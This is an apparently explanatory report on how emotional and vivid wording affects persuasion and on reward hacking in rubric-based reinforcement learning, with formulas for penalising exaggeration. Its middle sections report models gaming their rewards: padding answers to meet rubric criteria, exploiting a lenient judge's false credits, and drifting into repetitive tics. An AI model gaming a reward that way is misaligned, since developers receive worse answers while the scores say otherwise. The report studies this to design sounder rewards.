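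The researchers asked people to compare each version with a different argument for the same side, then checked whether the winner changed. They avoided a direct comparison of the two versions because people may have theories about whether emotion ought to count. They used 250 sets of arguments in English and German.

The verdict stayed the same in about 54 to 62% of cases, depending on the collection. In parliamentary debates, added emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In arguments from an English online portal, it helped and hurt about equally often. In a German collection on health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%. Chen and Eger point out that topics in the German collection often call for factual evidence. A report on bus journey times also needs such evidence, so a dramatic rewrite might well be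 less convincing than a plain one.

Emotional wording can also hide bad reasoning. For *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had a model add emotional appeal to 200 short arguments with known fallacies. One argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people are keeping them, and the model added a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching them "playfully dart around the room". Other rewrites added a personal story or swapped in loaded words, such as "tragically unhealthy" for "unhealthy".

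Three people read each argument, named the fallacy if they saw one and rated how convincing the argument was. Their accuracy at naming the fallacy, measured by F1 score (1 is perfect), fell 14.5%, from 0.563 for the originals to about 0.48 for the emotional versions. Yet they found the emotional versions only 0.04 standard deviations more convincing.

Loaded words made fallacies harder to identify (an F1 score of 0.473), but people found those arguments slightly less convincing than the originals. A developer who only asked readers whether a text had convinced them would miss the harm that loaded words do to readers' understanding.

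The size of the effect is uncertain. The arguments were textbook examples that convinced almost nobody, with an average rating of 1.67 out of 5, so there was little conviction to gain or lose. Some rewrites may also have changed the fallacy itself, in which case a reader who correctly named the new one would have lowered the score. In a preliminary test of eight models, 89% of rewrites preserved the original reasoning.

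The researchers also planned to test "vivid language", meaning descriptive, sensory or emotionally charged words, but dropped it because it often disrupted the original reasoning. The study therefore didn't test whether vivid wording hides fallacies from readers. But the disruption shows that a model asked to make an argument more vivid may change its meaning, which is a stronger reason to check facts and logic than to limit adjectives.

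### Vividness that fits the message

In *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, Smith and Shaffer (2000) proposed that the results of experiments on vividness conflict partly because some images fit the message and others don't. They gave each of 45 students one of three versions of a text on the dangers of smoking, drinking and overeating, then asked them to recall its arguments.

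| Version | How it describes the effect of alcohol on drivers | Vividness rating (1 to 9) | Arguments recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Slower reactions make an accident more likely | 6.40 | 4.17 |
| Vivid, off the theme | Reactions slow "to a snail's pace" | 7.93 | 4.18 |
| Vivid, on the theme | Slower reactions risk "bloody, bone-crushing accidents" | 8.07 | 6.46 |

Readers rated the two vivid versions about equally vivid, so a vividness score could not have distinguished them, but only the version whose images illustrated the dangers improved recall. That version was far from restrained. Besides the bone-crushing accidents, it described purple, bloated livers and a smoker's "putrid odor". A penalty on lurid wording would have removed images that may have helped students remember the arguments. Each group had only about 15 students, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

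A second experiment, with 288 students, tested whether vividness affects how carefully people weigh an argument. The text argued that airlines should not publicise every terrorist threat, and gave either strong or weak reasons. Readers who pay attention should be more persuaded by the strong reasons. On a nine-point scale, the gap in attitudes between readers given strong reasons and those given weak ones was 2.59 points when the images fitted the message, 2.08 for the plain text and 1.19 when the images did not fit.

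Across the whole group, only the two vivid versions differed from each other by a statistically reliable amount. Among students who don't particularly enjoy effortful thinking, both vivid versions also differed reliably from the plain one. The images made no clear difference to students who do enjoy it. An unsuitable metaphor may therefore do most harm to casual listeners, and a paid expert rater, who studies the text closely, could overlook the problem.

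The wider literature doesn't settle whether fit is the explanation. In a meta-analysis, Blondé and Girandola compared experiments that used fitting images with those that used unfitting ones and found no significant difference. But the experiments also differed in topic, audience and materials, which could hide a real effect. Smith and Shaffer varied fit within a single experiment, so their test is more direct, though much smaller.

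*Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984) offers another explanation, that vividness helps or hurts depending on how favourable the information in a person's mind is. If so, vividness could hurt even the well-judged bus-lane text. Comparing six minutes to a cup of coffee might please one commuter and remind another how little time the new lane saves.

The average benefit of vividness may also be smaller than it first looks. When Blondé and Girandola removed outliers, the average fell by almost half, to 0.17 of a standard deviation for attitudes and 0.22 for intentions. In 8 of the 37 experiments that measured attitudes, the vivid message did worse than the pallid one.

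Other choices about how to present a message are similarly unreliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to stress gains or losses. The average effect of a choice was typically a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations.

They also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the next study's result is likely to fall, while a confidence interval only estimates where the average lies. The prediction intervals generally included both positive and negative values, so the choice that works better on average can easily work worse the next time. A writer who tones down a vivid speech will therefore probably lose little persuasive force, but can't count on gaining any.

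#### Is there a peak?

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the effect of messages that make people feel guilty follows a line or a curve. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication*, a meta-analysis of 26 results, tested for both a line and a peak like the one in the approval curve, and found neither. The amount of guilt people felt was unrelated to how well the messages worked.

Results for guilt may not apply to vividness, and pooling audiences with different peaks can hide a curve. Still, a developer who wants to penalise texts above some strength needs evidence that responses decline above that strength among the people who will read them.

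### Enthusiasm, hesitation and trust

Readers may also judge the author by the style. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* (König and Jucks, 2019) showed 270 people a post from an online health forum explaining a brain-imaging technology. Half of the posts were neutral, and half added enthusiastic remarks such as "I think the topic is fascinating!" The post's author introduced himself as either a university scientist or a lobbyist for the industry.

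Readers of the enthusiastic post found its author more manipulative and less knowledgeable, and the information less credible. The researchers had expected enthusiasm to help, partly because studies link teachers' enthusiasm to students' interest and achievement. Enthusiasm also lowered ratings of the scientist's integrity and goodwill, but not the lobbyist's. Perhaps readers expected salesmanship from a lobbyist and were put off when a scientist sounded the same.

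This is the most direct evidence that emphatic language can reduce trust in an author. However, the question came from someone who wanted a brief, reliable introduction to a disputed technology, and people at a school science fair might react differently to the same remarks.

For orality, the closest evidence comes from research on "powerless" language, speech habits that listeners associate with low social status, such as hesitations ("uhhh", "you know"), hedges ("I guess") and tag questions ("isn't it?"). Sparks and Areni (2008) explain in *Style Versus Substance* that people rate speakers who avoid these habits as more intelligent, competent and credible, and even more sociable. Sun and colleagues' example of orality, a sentence about the conference calendar, contains an "uh" and a "y'know?", so it might score well on orality while making the speaker sound less competent.

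The effect on persuasion took longer to establish. Early studies found no effect. A 1998 experiment found one for audio and video recordings but not for written transcripts, and later experiments found it in print as well. *Language power and persuasion* (Areni and Sparks, 2005) describes one of these later experiments, in which powerless language affected attitudes toward an electronic product whether people read the message or watched it on video.

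Hesitations can also distract people from the content. In earlier experiments that Sparks and Areni describe, powerless language made people think more about the speaker and less about the arguments. In one experiment, it also reduced the advantage of strong arguments over weak ones.

These experiments used many markers of hesitant speech at once. In their own study, Sparks and Areni put 18 verbal hesitations, 12 hedges and six tag questions into a roughly 600-word testimonial for a computer scanner, or about one marker for every 17 words. The results can't show whether one "you know" in a five-minute speech does any harm.

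Some features of spoken language can raise trust. König and Jucks cite an experiment in which writers of health posts seemed more trustworthy when they wrote "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction". The orality score in the public-speaking benchmark counts both everyday words and fillers as signs of orality. If everyday words raise trust and frequent fillers lower it, only the fillers need limiting, but a penalty on high orality scores would discourage both.

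### Whose judgment should a penalty encode?

Lay listeners are the natural first choice as judges, because they have to listen to the speech. But asking them only which version they like would favour sentimental stories, and asking only which version convinces them would not reveal faults they had overlooked in the arguments. Substitutes for them are also hard to find. When Chen and Eger gave 11 language models the same comparisons that people had judged, the models reproduced the overall pattern of human responses but predicted individual verdicts poorly.

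Experts notice overwriting and agree with one another more than ordinary readers do, so their ratings are easier to turn into a consistent rule. That consistency helps only if experts share the audience's taste. Otherwise, the rule could penalise a story that most readers would enjoy. WritingPreferenceBench's annotators had eight hours of training, so they may be closer to experts than to ordinary readers. Experts are better suited to finding errors that an audience can't easily see, such as a fallacy or a lost fact.

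The user who commissions a text knows the occasion. A campaign manager may reasonably want more drama than a lecturer, and political speeches in the public-speaking benchmark were more vivid than course teaching. But the user's interests can conflict with the audience's. A lobbyist might be pleased if loaded words distracted readers from a weak argument. Users should therefore be able to choose how lively a text is, but not to turn off checks on its facts and reasoning.

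Within those limits, the intended audience's judgment matters most, and developers need to measure liking, trust and understanding separately. The transport office could read each version of the bus-lane text to a different group of residents, then ask whether they enjoyed the speech, whether they believed the speaker and how many minutes the new lane saves. If residents enjoyed the theatrical version more but couldn't answer the last question, that version would have failed, because the office wanted them to know that the lane saves six minutes.

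## What happens when a model is trained on a rubric that mostly lists what to include?

Training can push a model much further from its usual writing than choosing among drafts can, so a gap in a rubric does more damage during training. The most detailed study of such gaps is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which covers medicine and science, not style. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions in both fields, using rubrics that mostly listed what a good answer should contain. The model learned to meet more of the criteria, but judges who didn't see the rubrics usually preferred the answers it had written before training.

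### The set-up

Each question came with its own rubric, made up of weighted criteria such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X". A model judge decided whether an answer met each criterion. All the weights were positive, so the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

If an answer met criteria with weights of 5 and 3 but missed one with a weight of 2, its reward was 0.8.

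The model being trained was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. It wrote 16 answers to each question, and the training algorithm made answers more likely if they scored above the average for that question. Separate training runs used about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions.

In each field, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues rated the judges by how often they agreed with the majority of a panel of three newer models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both fields. The panel later graded the trained models but had no part in the training.

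When the strong judge and the panel disagree, either could be wrong. The panel's members matched human experts' rubric-based grades no better than GPT-OSS-120B did. All four scored about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A model can earn undeserved reward when the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or when the answer meets the criteria but has a fault that none of them covers. Mahmoud and colleagues measured these two problems separately.

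To find the judge's mistakes, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. With the weak judge, all three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits in medicine early in training and 65% by the end. In science, the figure rose from 63% to 75%. Meanwhile, the training reward climbed steeply, but the reward calculated from the panel's verdicts rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, the panel rejected 15 to 28% of new credits, and the share didn't grow.

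Training larger models did not solve the problem. When models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, the share of rejected credits rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the small model.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, each about a third of the total. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer didn't state, or gave credit for a related point instead of the required one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same.

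Judges seem just as likely to make such mistakes with criteria for style. A rubric might ask for "an analogy that explains a complex idea". The treasure chest in GPT-3.5's speech on triangulated categories is an analogy but explains nothing. A judge that checks only whether there is an analogy would give it full credit.

### When the rubric leaves out a fault

In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model on 500 questions. When it used the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

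The panel's ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. All three panel members found the same pattern. A stronger judge reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by about 1 with the strong judge. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong judge.

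Even when rating without rubrics, the panel had explicit instructions to consider conciseness and pay special attention to factual correctness. Under these instructions, a short answer without errors had to score higher than a long list with several mistakes. The trained model's answers differed from the original's in roughly this way, so the instructions may have increased the preference for the original. The instructions are sensible for grading medical advice, but no patients or doctors took part in this comparison.

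Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning signal that doesn't require the panel. The model writes answers with the rubric, and the researchers calculate how much less probable those answers would be if the model were given only the question. This difference shrinks as the model learns to satisfy the rubric. With the weak judge, it stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked, so it would have been a good cue to stop training. With the strong judge, it kept shrinking to the end, even in the medical run where the panel, judging without the rubrics, preferred the original model. Researchers can therefore use the signal to detect that the judge has become unreliable, but not that the rubric is missing something.

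### Presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics focused too much on what to include and too little on what to avoid. It is easy to list the facts an answer should contain, but much harder to list every way it could become misleading, bloated or irrelevant.

A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which it meets by avoiding errors or other faults, accounted for 8.6%. The remaining criteria fitted neither type.

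| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight (%) | Met by original model (%) | Met by trained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| A list of items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| A style, such as plain language | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| A mention of a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| **All presence-based criteria** | **90.2** | **27.6** | **42.5** |
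| No false statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| No breach of a specific restriction | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence-based criteria** | **8.6** | **51.6** | **49.6** |

Scores for safety disclaimers rose most, by 34.9 percentage points. These criteria are also among the easiest to meet, because advice to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer.

The weights did little to discourage faults. On a 100-point rubric, the model gained about 13.4 points on presence-based criteria and lost less than 0.2 on absence-based criteria. Even if it had failed every absence-based criterion, it would still have scored about 9 points more than the original model.

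The average answer also grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers compared answers to the same question at eight stages of training. Longer answers tended to meet more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length was unrelated to how many absence-based criteria an answer met. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also made more claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims was no higher, so these answers probably had more errors only because they made more claims.

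#### The comparison with HealthBench

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. On HealthBench's questions, the same trained model met 49.3% of the presence-based criteria, up from 40.6% for the original model. It met 70.9% of the absence-based criteria, nearly the same as the original model's 71.2%.

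The two ways of grading conflicted less here. Among the 718 questions on which both methods produced a clear winner, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% when it graded with the rubrics and the original model on 57% when it graded without them. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's better balance, but balance can't explain all of it, because the model never trained on HealthBench's rubrics and the panel didn't see them when it rated overall quality. The questions probably made a difference too. Answers to HealthBench's questions became about two thirds longer during training, while answers to the other medical questions nearly tripled in length.

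#### Is the imbalance the cause?

The evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. A direct test would involve training several models on the same questions and changing only the balance of the rubric, but they left reweighting and additional negative criteria for later work. They also ran each configuration only once, so how much the results would vary by chance is unknown.

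Presence-based criteria are not the only possible explanation for excess length. Gao and colleagues saw models produce overlong answers under reward models that used no rubric. Whether a criterion counts as presence-based also depends partly on its wording. A request for "clear, jargon-free language" counts as presence-based, although "contains no jargon" would ask for much the same thing.

The explanation is still plausible, because the rubric's weights rewarded adding content much more than avoiding faults. But it is uncertain how much of the decline a different balance of weights would have prevented.

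### From medical answers to speeches

Scores for vividness and orality have a more extreme version of the same structure. The guidelines that Sun and colleagues gave their raters listed features to look for, such as figurative language and fillers, but nothing that a speech should avoid.

Adding a single criterion against exaggeration might not be enough. A rubric for the bus-lane speech could have ten criteria worth 10 points each. Nine reward something the speech might include, such as both journey times, a metaphor or a question to the audience, and the tenth rewards avoiding exaggeration. A restrained speech that meets five of the nine and the tenth would score 60. An exaggerated speech that meets seven of the nine but fails the tenth would score 70.

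*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how a rubric that mostly lists what to include could lead a model to pad its answers to seem complete, or to repeat the rubric's keywords without meeting its requirements. Shan and Shao present this as their own synthesis of the literature, but they regard it as established that too much optimization against an imperfect reward makes results worse.

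The medical results also may not apply to speeches. Style criteria made up only 11.3% of the weight in the medical rubrics, and the model's success on them rose by just 5.7 points, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when style is the main goal. Theatricality in a speech is also less clearly a fault than a false medical claim, because some audiences enjoy it.

The problem could be worse for style. The medical criteria were all-or-nothing, so a second disclaimer earned no extra reward, but a trained scorer for vividness may keep rewarding extra metaphors.

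### Training runs that drifted toward excess

No published study appears to have trained a model on a rubric for vividness or orality and measured whether its writing became theatrical. The closest cases used other kinds of reward, usually from reward models trained on people's preferences. They can't test the effect of criteria that list what to include, but they show what training on a stylistic reward can do.

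#### Goblins and galaxies

In the best-known case, ChatGPT began to fill its metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes this to a reward for playful language, which the company used to train its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem.

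Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy instructions as in samples with them, even though the reward applied only to the latter. A developer who rewards vividness only in speeches could therefore also find more metaphors in the model's reports.

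OpenAI does not give the absolute frequency of "goblin", so the word may still be rare after a 175% rise. OpenAI also instructed the Nerdy personality to use playful language, which accounts for some of the mentions of creatures.

An experiment with short stories had a more damaging result. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model using a reward model that had learned from people's choices between stories. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on a separate test of creative writing fell from a peak of 58.9 out of 100 to 54.8. By the end, almost all of its stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

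In a parallel run with the same reward model, another language model was prompted to find faults that the reward seemed to encourage. It found dialogue that sounded profound but made no sense, sentimental epilogues that went on too long, and stakes inflated to a cosmic scale. In one story, only a sheep protected a continent from destruction. Because the reviewer was looking for faults, its list doesn't show how common they were. The count of "galactic" is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

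#### Sounding spoken

Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to reply to counselling clients, using a reward based on clinical psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. Between the run's best point and its end, a rating that covers naturalness and freedom from repeated phrases fell from 3.29 to 2.52 on a scale of 1 to 6.

Starting one reply with "Okay" is fine, just as one goblin can be charming. The fault is repetition across many replies, which a grader that sees each reply on its own can't detect. Similarly, a rubric for a single speech could catch a speech with ten fillers, but not a model that opens every speech with the same one.

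*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also rewarded a chatbot for sounding human, using language models to judge whether its lines came from a person or a machine. The reward kept rising while the chatbot's output became strange. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that one of these texts was highly repetitive and "emotionally saturated", yet judged it to be human with a confidence of 95. It took the broken phrases at the end as a sign of a person overcome by feeling. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often such texts appeared.

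The only case here with ratings from human listeners involves audio. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), one training run produced speech for older adults that contained more than twice as much silence as recordings of human speakers and lasted over 43% longer. Older listeners gave it some of the lowest ratings in the experiment. Pauses can make speech easier to follow, but this system evidently added too many. *HPRO* (2026) likewise warns that training for emotional speech can raise emotion scores while making the speech harder to understand.

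#### Padding instead of drama

Other writing rewards encouraged padding more than theatrical language. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained with a conventional reward model wrote responses that were 45% longer than those from a model trained with the paper's method, and that contained about seven times as much needless explanation or self-praise. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports stock openings such as "Early morning..." and sophisticated-sounding words that added nothing to the meaning, but doesn't say how common they were.

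In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to talk like people wrote implausibly long monologues and were excessively polite. A reward for suitable length only led to other tricks. These tricks worked less well on a stronger judge, Claude 4.5 Opus, which is consistent with the difference between the weak and strong judges in medicine.

#### A weakness that training did not exploit

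A flawed reward doesn't always lead to excess. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) describes training a model for good-humoured conversation, where part of the reward was the probability that an audience model would respond with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to a reply multiplied that probability by about 580 on average, so the model could have raised its reward by adding "Haha!" to its jokes.

The laughter rate barely rose, from 5.39% for the original model to 5.99% in the final run. By then, Larson had set the system to remove most forms of laughter before scoring. The filter missed three emoji and "xD", which still raised the score sharply, but the model almost never used them.

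The training may have been too weak to produce the trick. The humour part of the score rose by only 0.0092, short of Larson's preset target of 0.015. The model also rarely used those symbols before training, and reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. Metaphors and fillers are much more common in ordinary writing, so training for vividness or orality would have many more chances to reward them.

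## How can a penalty for exaggeration be written into a score?

A penalty for exaggeration changes which text wins only if it takes away more points than the exaggeration earns. Developers can subtract points for exaggeration, compare a text's style with that of human texts, withhold credit for vividness from an overdone text, check the facts separately, or measure how much stronger the wording is than the source's. The arithmetic is simple in each case, but getting a judge or a program to recognise exaggeration is harder.

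### Negative points

The most direct penalty is a criterion with a negative weight, such as −6 points for "The wording is more dramatic than the occasion warrants". Researchers usually convert the points into a reward between 0 and 1, and two formulas for this are common.

Mahmoud and colleagues give a formula that credits a text for every fault it avoids, although none of the rubrics in their own experiments had negative weights:

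reward = (M + A) / (P + N)

M is the total weight of the positive criteria the text meets, and A is the total size of the penalties it avoids. P and N are the totals for all the positive criteria and all the penalties in the rubric.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of rubric-based training that concentrates on medical advice, instead subtracts L, the total size of the penalties that the text incurs:

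reward = (M − L) / P

If the result is negative, the reward is 0.

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for a comparison and 5 for a concrete example, and has one penalty for exaggeration. An exaggerated text has both the comparison and the example but gets the penalty, while a plain text has only the example and no penalty. The table shows the reward for each text at different penalty sizes.

| Size of penalty | Exaggerated text, crediting avoided faults | Plain text, crediting avoided faults | Exaggerated text, subtracting penalties | Plain text, subtracting penalties |
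|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.50 |

With either formula, the plain text scores higher only if the penalty is more than 5 points, because the exaggerated text scored 5 points higher before the penalty. With the earlier ten-criterion rubric for the bus-lane speech, the exaggerated version scored 20 points higher, so only a criterion worth more than 20 points would have reversed the result.

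Because A equals N − L, the formula that credits avoided faults can also be written as (M − L + N) / (P + N). Both formulas only shift and rescale M − L, so for any one rubric they rank texts in the same order until the subtraction formula reaches 0. The choice between them makes little difference to training methods that normalise each answer's reward against other answers to the same prompt, because normalising cancels the shift and the rescaling. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses such a method.

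The formulas differ when penalties are large. With a penalty of 12, subtraction gives an exaggerated text 0 whether it meets both positive criteria or neither, so training does not favor the better text. Crediting avoided faults gives these two texts different scores, but it gives a blank page 0.55, more than the 0.45 for the exaggerated text that meets both criteria. In this example, a penalty above 10 makes writing nothing better than exaggerating, so the sensible range is between 5 and 10.

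These limits assume that the judge always recognises exaggeration. If it flags 60% of exaggerated texts and wrongly flags 10% of plain ones, exaggerated texts lose more than plain ones by an average of only half the penalty. The penalty then has to exceed 10 instead of 5 when avoided faults earn credit.

The wording of the criterion should also depend on which mistakes the judge tends to make. Compared with Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, one candidate judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly marked 37.1% of the medical criteria as met and only 1.0% as unmet. A judge with this bias would probably mark restrained texts as exaggerated if the criterion were "The text is exaggerated", and mark theatrical texts as restrained if it were "The text is free of exaggeration". When avoided faults earn credit, a weight of −6 on the first wording has the same effect as +6 on the second, so a developer can choose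 whichever wording leads to fewer mistakes.

#### Penalties for purple prose

Negative points are already common in medical benchmarks. HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, includes criteria that subtract points for undesirable behaviour, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that recent evaluations on HealthBench also penalise longer answers.

Some writing benchmarks mark down purple prose, which is prose so ornate that it distracts from what it describes. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), human assessors rate long stories from 0 to 100 on five qualities. For style and creativity, their guidelines list "purple prose" and forced, melodramatic metaphors as reasons for a lower score, along with stilted phrasing and clichés. The guidelines don't set a deduction for any of these faults, so two assessors who both dislike a metaphor may deduct very different amounts. Readers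 also can't tell from a low score whether a story was overwritten or dull.

*POLARIS* (2026), which trains small models to write long stories, scores generic prose and overwrought prose separately. The first item covers prose that could fit any story. The second runs up to 20, with higher marks for worse writing. A mark of 0 to 4 means selective use of figurative language, 5 to 9 means occasional purple flourishes, and 15 to 20 means relentlessly overwrought prose. This item applies "when style outruns meaning", and also when metaphors and similes crowd out plain prose, even if no single line is forced. The second condition matters for speeches because a judge that looks at one sentence at a time could accept each of ten metaphors in a row.

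### Distance from human texts

Instead of asking a judge whether a text is exaggerated, a developer can compare its style score with the scores of human texts. The simplest penalty is the distance from a human average, h:

penalty = |x − h|

Here x is the text's own score. Sun and colleagues' results for texts of about 800 tokens show how much this changes a ranking. They tested six models with two kinds of prompt, giving twelve sets of speeches. The table shows how far some of these sets, and GPT-3.5's plain paraphrases, are from three human averages for vividness.

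| Text | Vividness | Distance from TED talks (42.67) | Distance from political speeches (54.91) | Distance from course teaching (33.77) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, concise prompt | 71.39 | 28.72 | 16.48 | 37.62 |
| GPT-3.5, enhanced prompt | 66.89 | 24.22 | 11.98 | 33.12 |
| Llama-2-13B, concise prompt | 52.57 | 9.90 | 2.34 | 18.80 |
| Llama-3-70B, enhanced prompt | 42.69 | 0.02 | 12.22 | 8.92 |
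| Plain paraphrase by GPT-3.5 | 34.92 | 7.75 | 19.99 | 1.15 |

Ranking the twelve by closeness to TED talks instead of by highest score moves GPT-3.5 with the concise prompt from first place to last. Llama-3-70B with the enhanced prompt, which warned against overdoing the style, then comes first. It is also closest to TED talks at 400 and 1,200 tokens, so its first place doesn't depend on the length of the text.

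The ranking depends on which genre is the standard. When political speeches are the standard, Llama-2-13B with the concise prompt ranks first, and Llama-3-70B with the enhanced prompt falls to eleventh, just behind one of GPT-3.5's two sets. When course teaching is the standard, the plain paraphrase ranks above every speech, although it was not written for listeners. A developer therefore has to choose a genre before calculating any distance and check separately that the text is a speech.

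The genre matters less for orality. Every set scored above all three human averages, so the set with the lowest score, again Llama-3-70B with the enhanced prompt (60.68), is the closest to each average.

A single target is also too strict, since good speeches differ from one another. A range allows for this:

penalty = k × (x − U) if x is above U, k × (L − x) if x is below L, and 0 otherwise

U and L are the upper and lower limits, and k sets how fast the penalty grows. If the limits are the averages for political speeches and course teaching, the penalty applies only to GPT-3.5's two sets and not to any of the ten sets by Llama models. That seems reasonable when the occasion is unknown, because GPT-3.5 was more vivid than every kind of human speech in the comparison.

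However, genre averages make poor limits because many individual talks fall outside them. Limits based on the scores of individual talks would be better, such as the range that contains the middle 90%, but they require a fair number of talks. Sun and colleagues had 99 TED talks of about 800 tokens but only 32 of about 400, and with 32 talks, one or two unusual speakers would determine the limits.

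#### A human text as the standard

A judge can also compare each text with a human text written for the same task. In most of the grading prompts for HoWToBench, the Chinese writing benchmark, Feng and colleagues fix the human text's score at 6 out of 10. A text that the judge considers better than the human one can score up to 10, so this method does not penalize distance from the human text. A judge that favors theatrical wording could still give a theatrical text top marks.

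The prompt for rhetoric counts forced metaphors as a fault and avoiding "excessive embellishment" as a strength, and the prompt for emotion counts exaggerated expression as a fault. But the rhetoric prompt sets a two-point deduction for mixing languages and no set deduction for excess, so the judge has to decide how many points to deduct for an overdone metaphor.

Feng and colleagues score logic with a scheme that might suit exaggeration better. The human text is fixed at 8. The judge starts every other text at 8 too, then can deduct up to 8 points for faults but add only 2 for advantages. If vividness were scored this way, a speech could gain little by being more vivid than a good human speaker but could lose a lot by being worse.

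### A gate on vividness

With a gate, an exaggerated text gets no credit for vividness at all:

vividness credit = v × (1 − e)

Here v is the number of points the text would otherwise earn, and e is 1 if the text is exaggerated and 0 if it isn't. In the example with two criteria worth 5 points each, the exaggerated text now gets 0 and the plain text gets 5. Adding more images can't make up for the loss, so the developer doesn't need to work out how large the penalty should be.

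This protection applies only to the points subject to the gate. If the rubric also gives 20 ungated points for orality and for engaging the audience, the exaggerated text can still win by earning more of those.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a stricter gate called ProRubric. It sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which describes a fault serious enough to cancel the group's points, such as advice that delays urgent care.

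Grouping criteria this way makes training reward a model more for improving on the criteria it usually fails than on those it usually meets. Suppose a group worth 10 points has two criteria, and a model meets one 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time, independently. If each criterion were scored separately for 5 points, raising either rate by 10 percentage points would add 0.5 points on average. When the model must meet both to earn the 10 points, raising the higher rate by the same amount adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, while raising the lower one adds 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9.

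This makes sense in medicine, where an answer that omits the emergency referral is a bad answer, but it suits style less well. A speech can be vivid with an example and no metaphor, but a group that requires both would give it no credit, which would push writers to add a metaphor. For vividness, it seems better to score each criterion separately and borrow only the failure clause.

The study also describes an easy way to test a gate before training. The researchers made small changes to answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised the ordinary weighted-sum reward by 0.3 points but lowered ProRubric's reward by 5.8. A harmless paraphrase moved either reward by about one point, so only the 5.8-point drop is large enough to mean much. Someone who grades speeches could add an overblown metaphor to 300 restrained speeches and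 check that the score falls by clearly more than it does after a paraphrase.

A gate has a sharp edge, since a text that is barely over the limit loses as much as a ridiculous one. If the judge rates the severity of exaggeration from 0 to 4, the credit could shrink in steps instead:

vividness credit = v × (1 − severity / 4)

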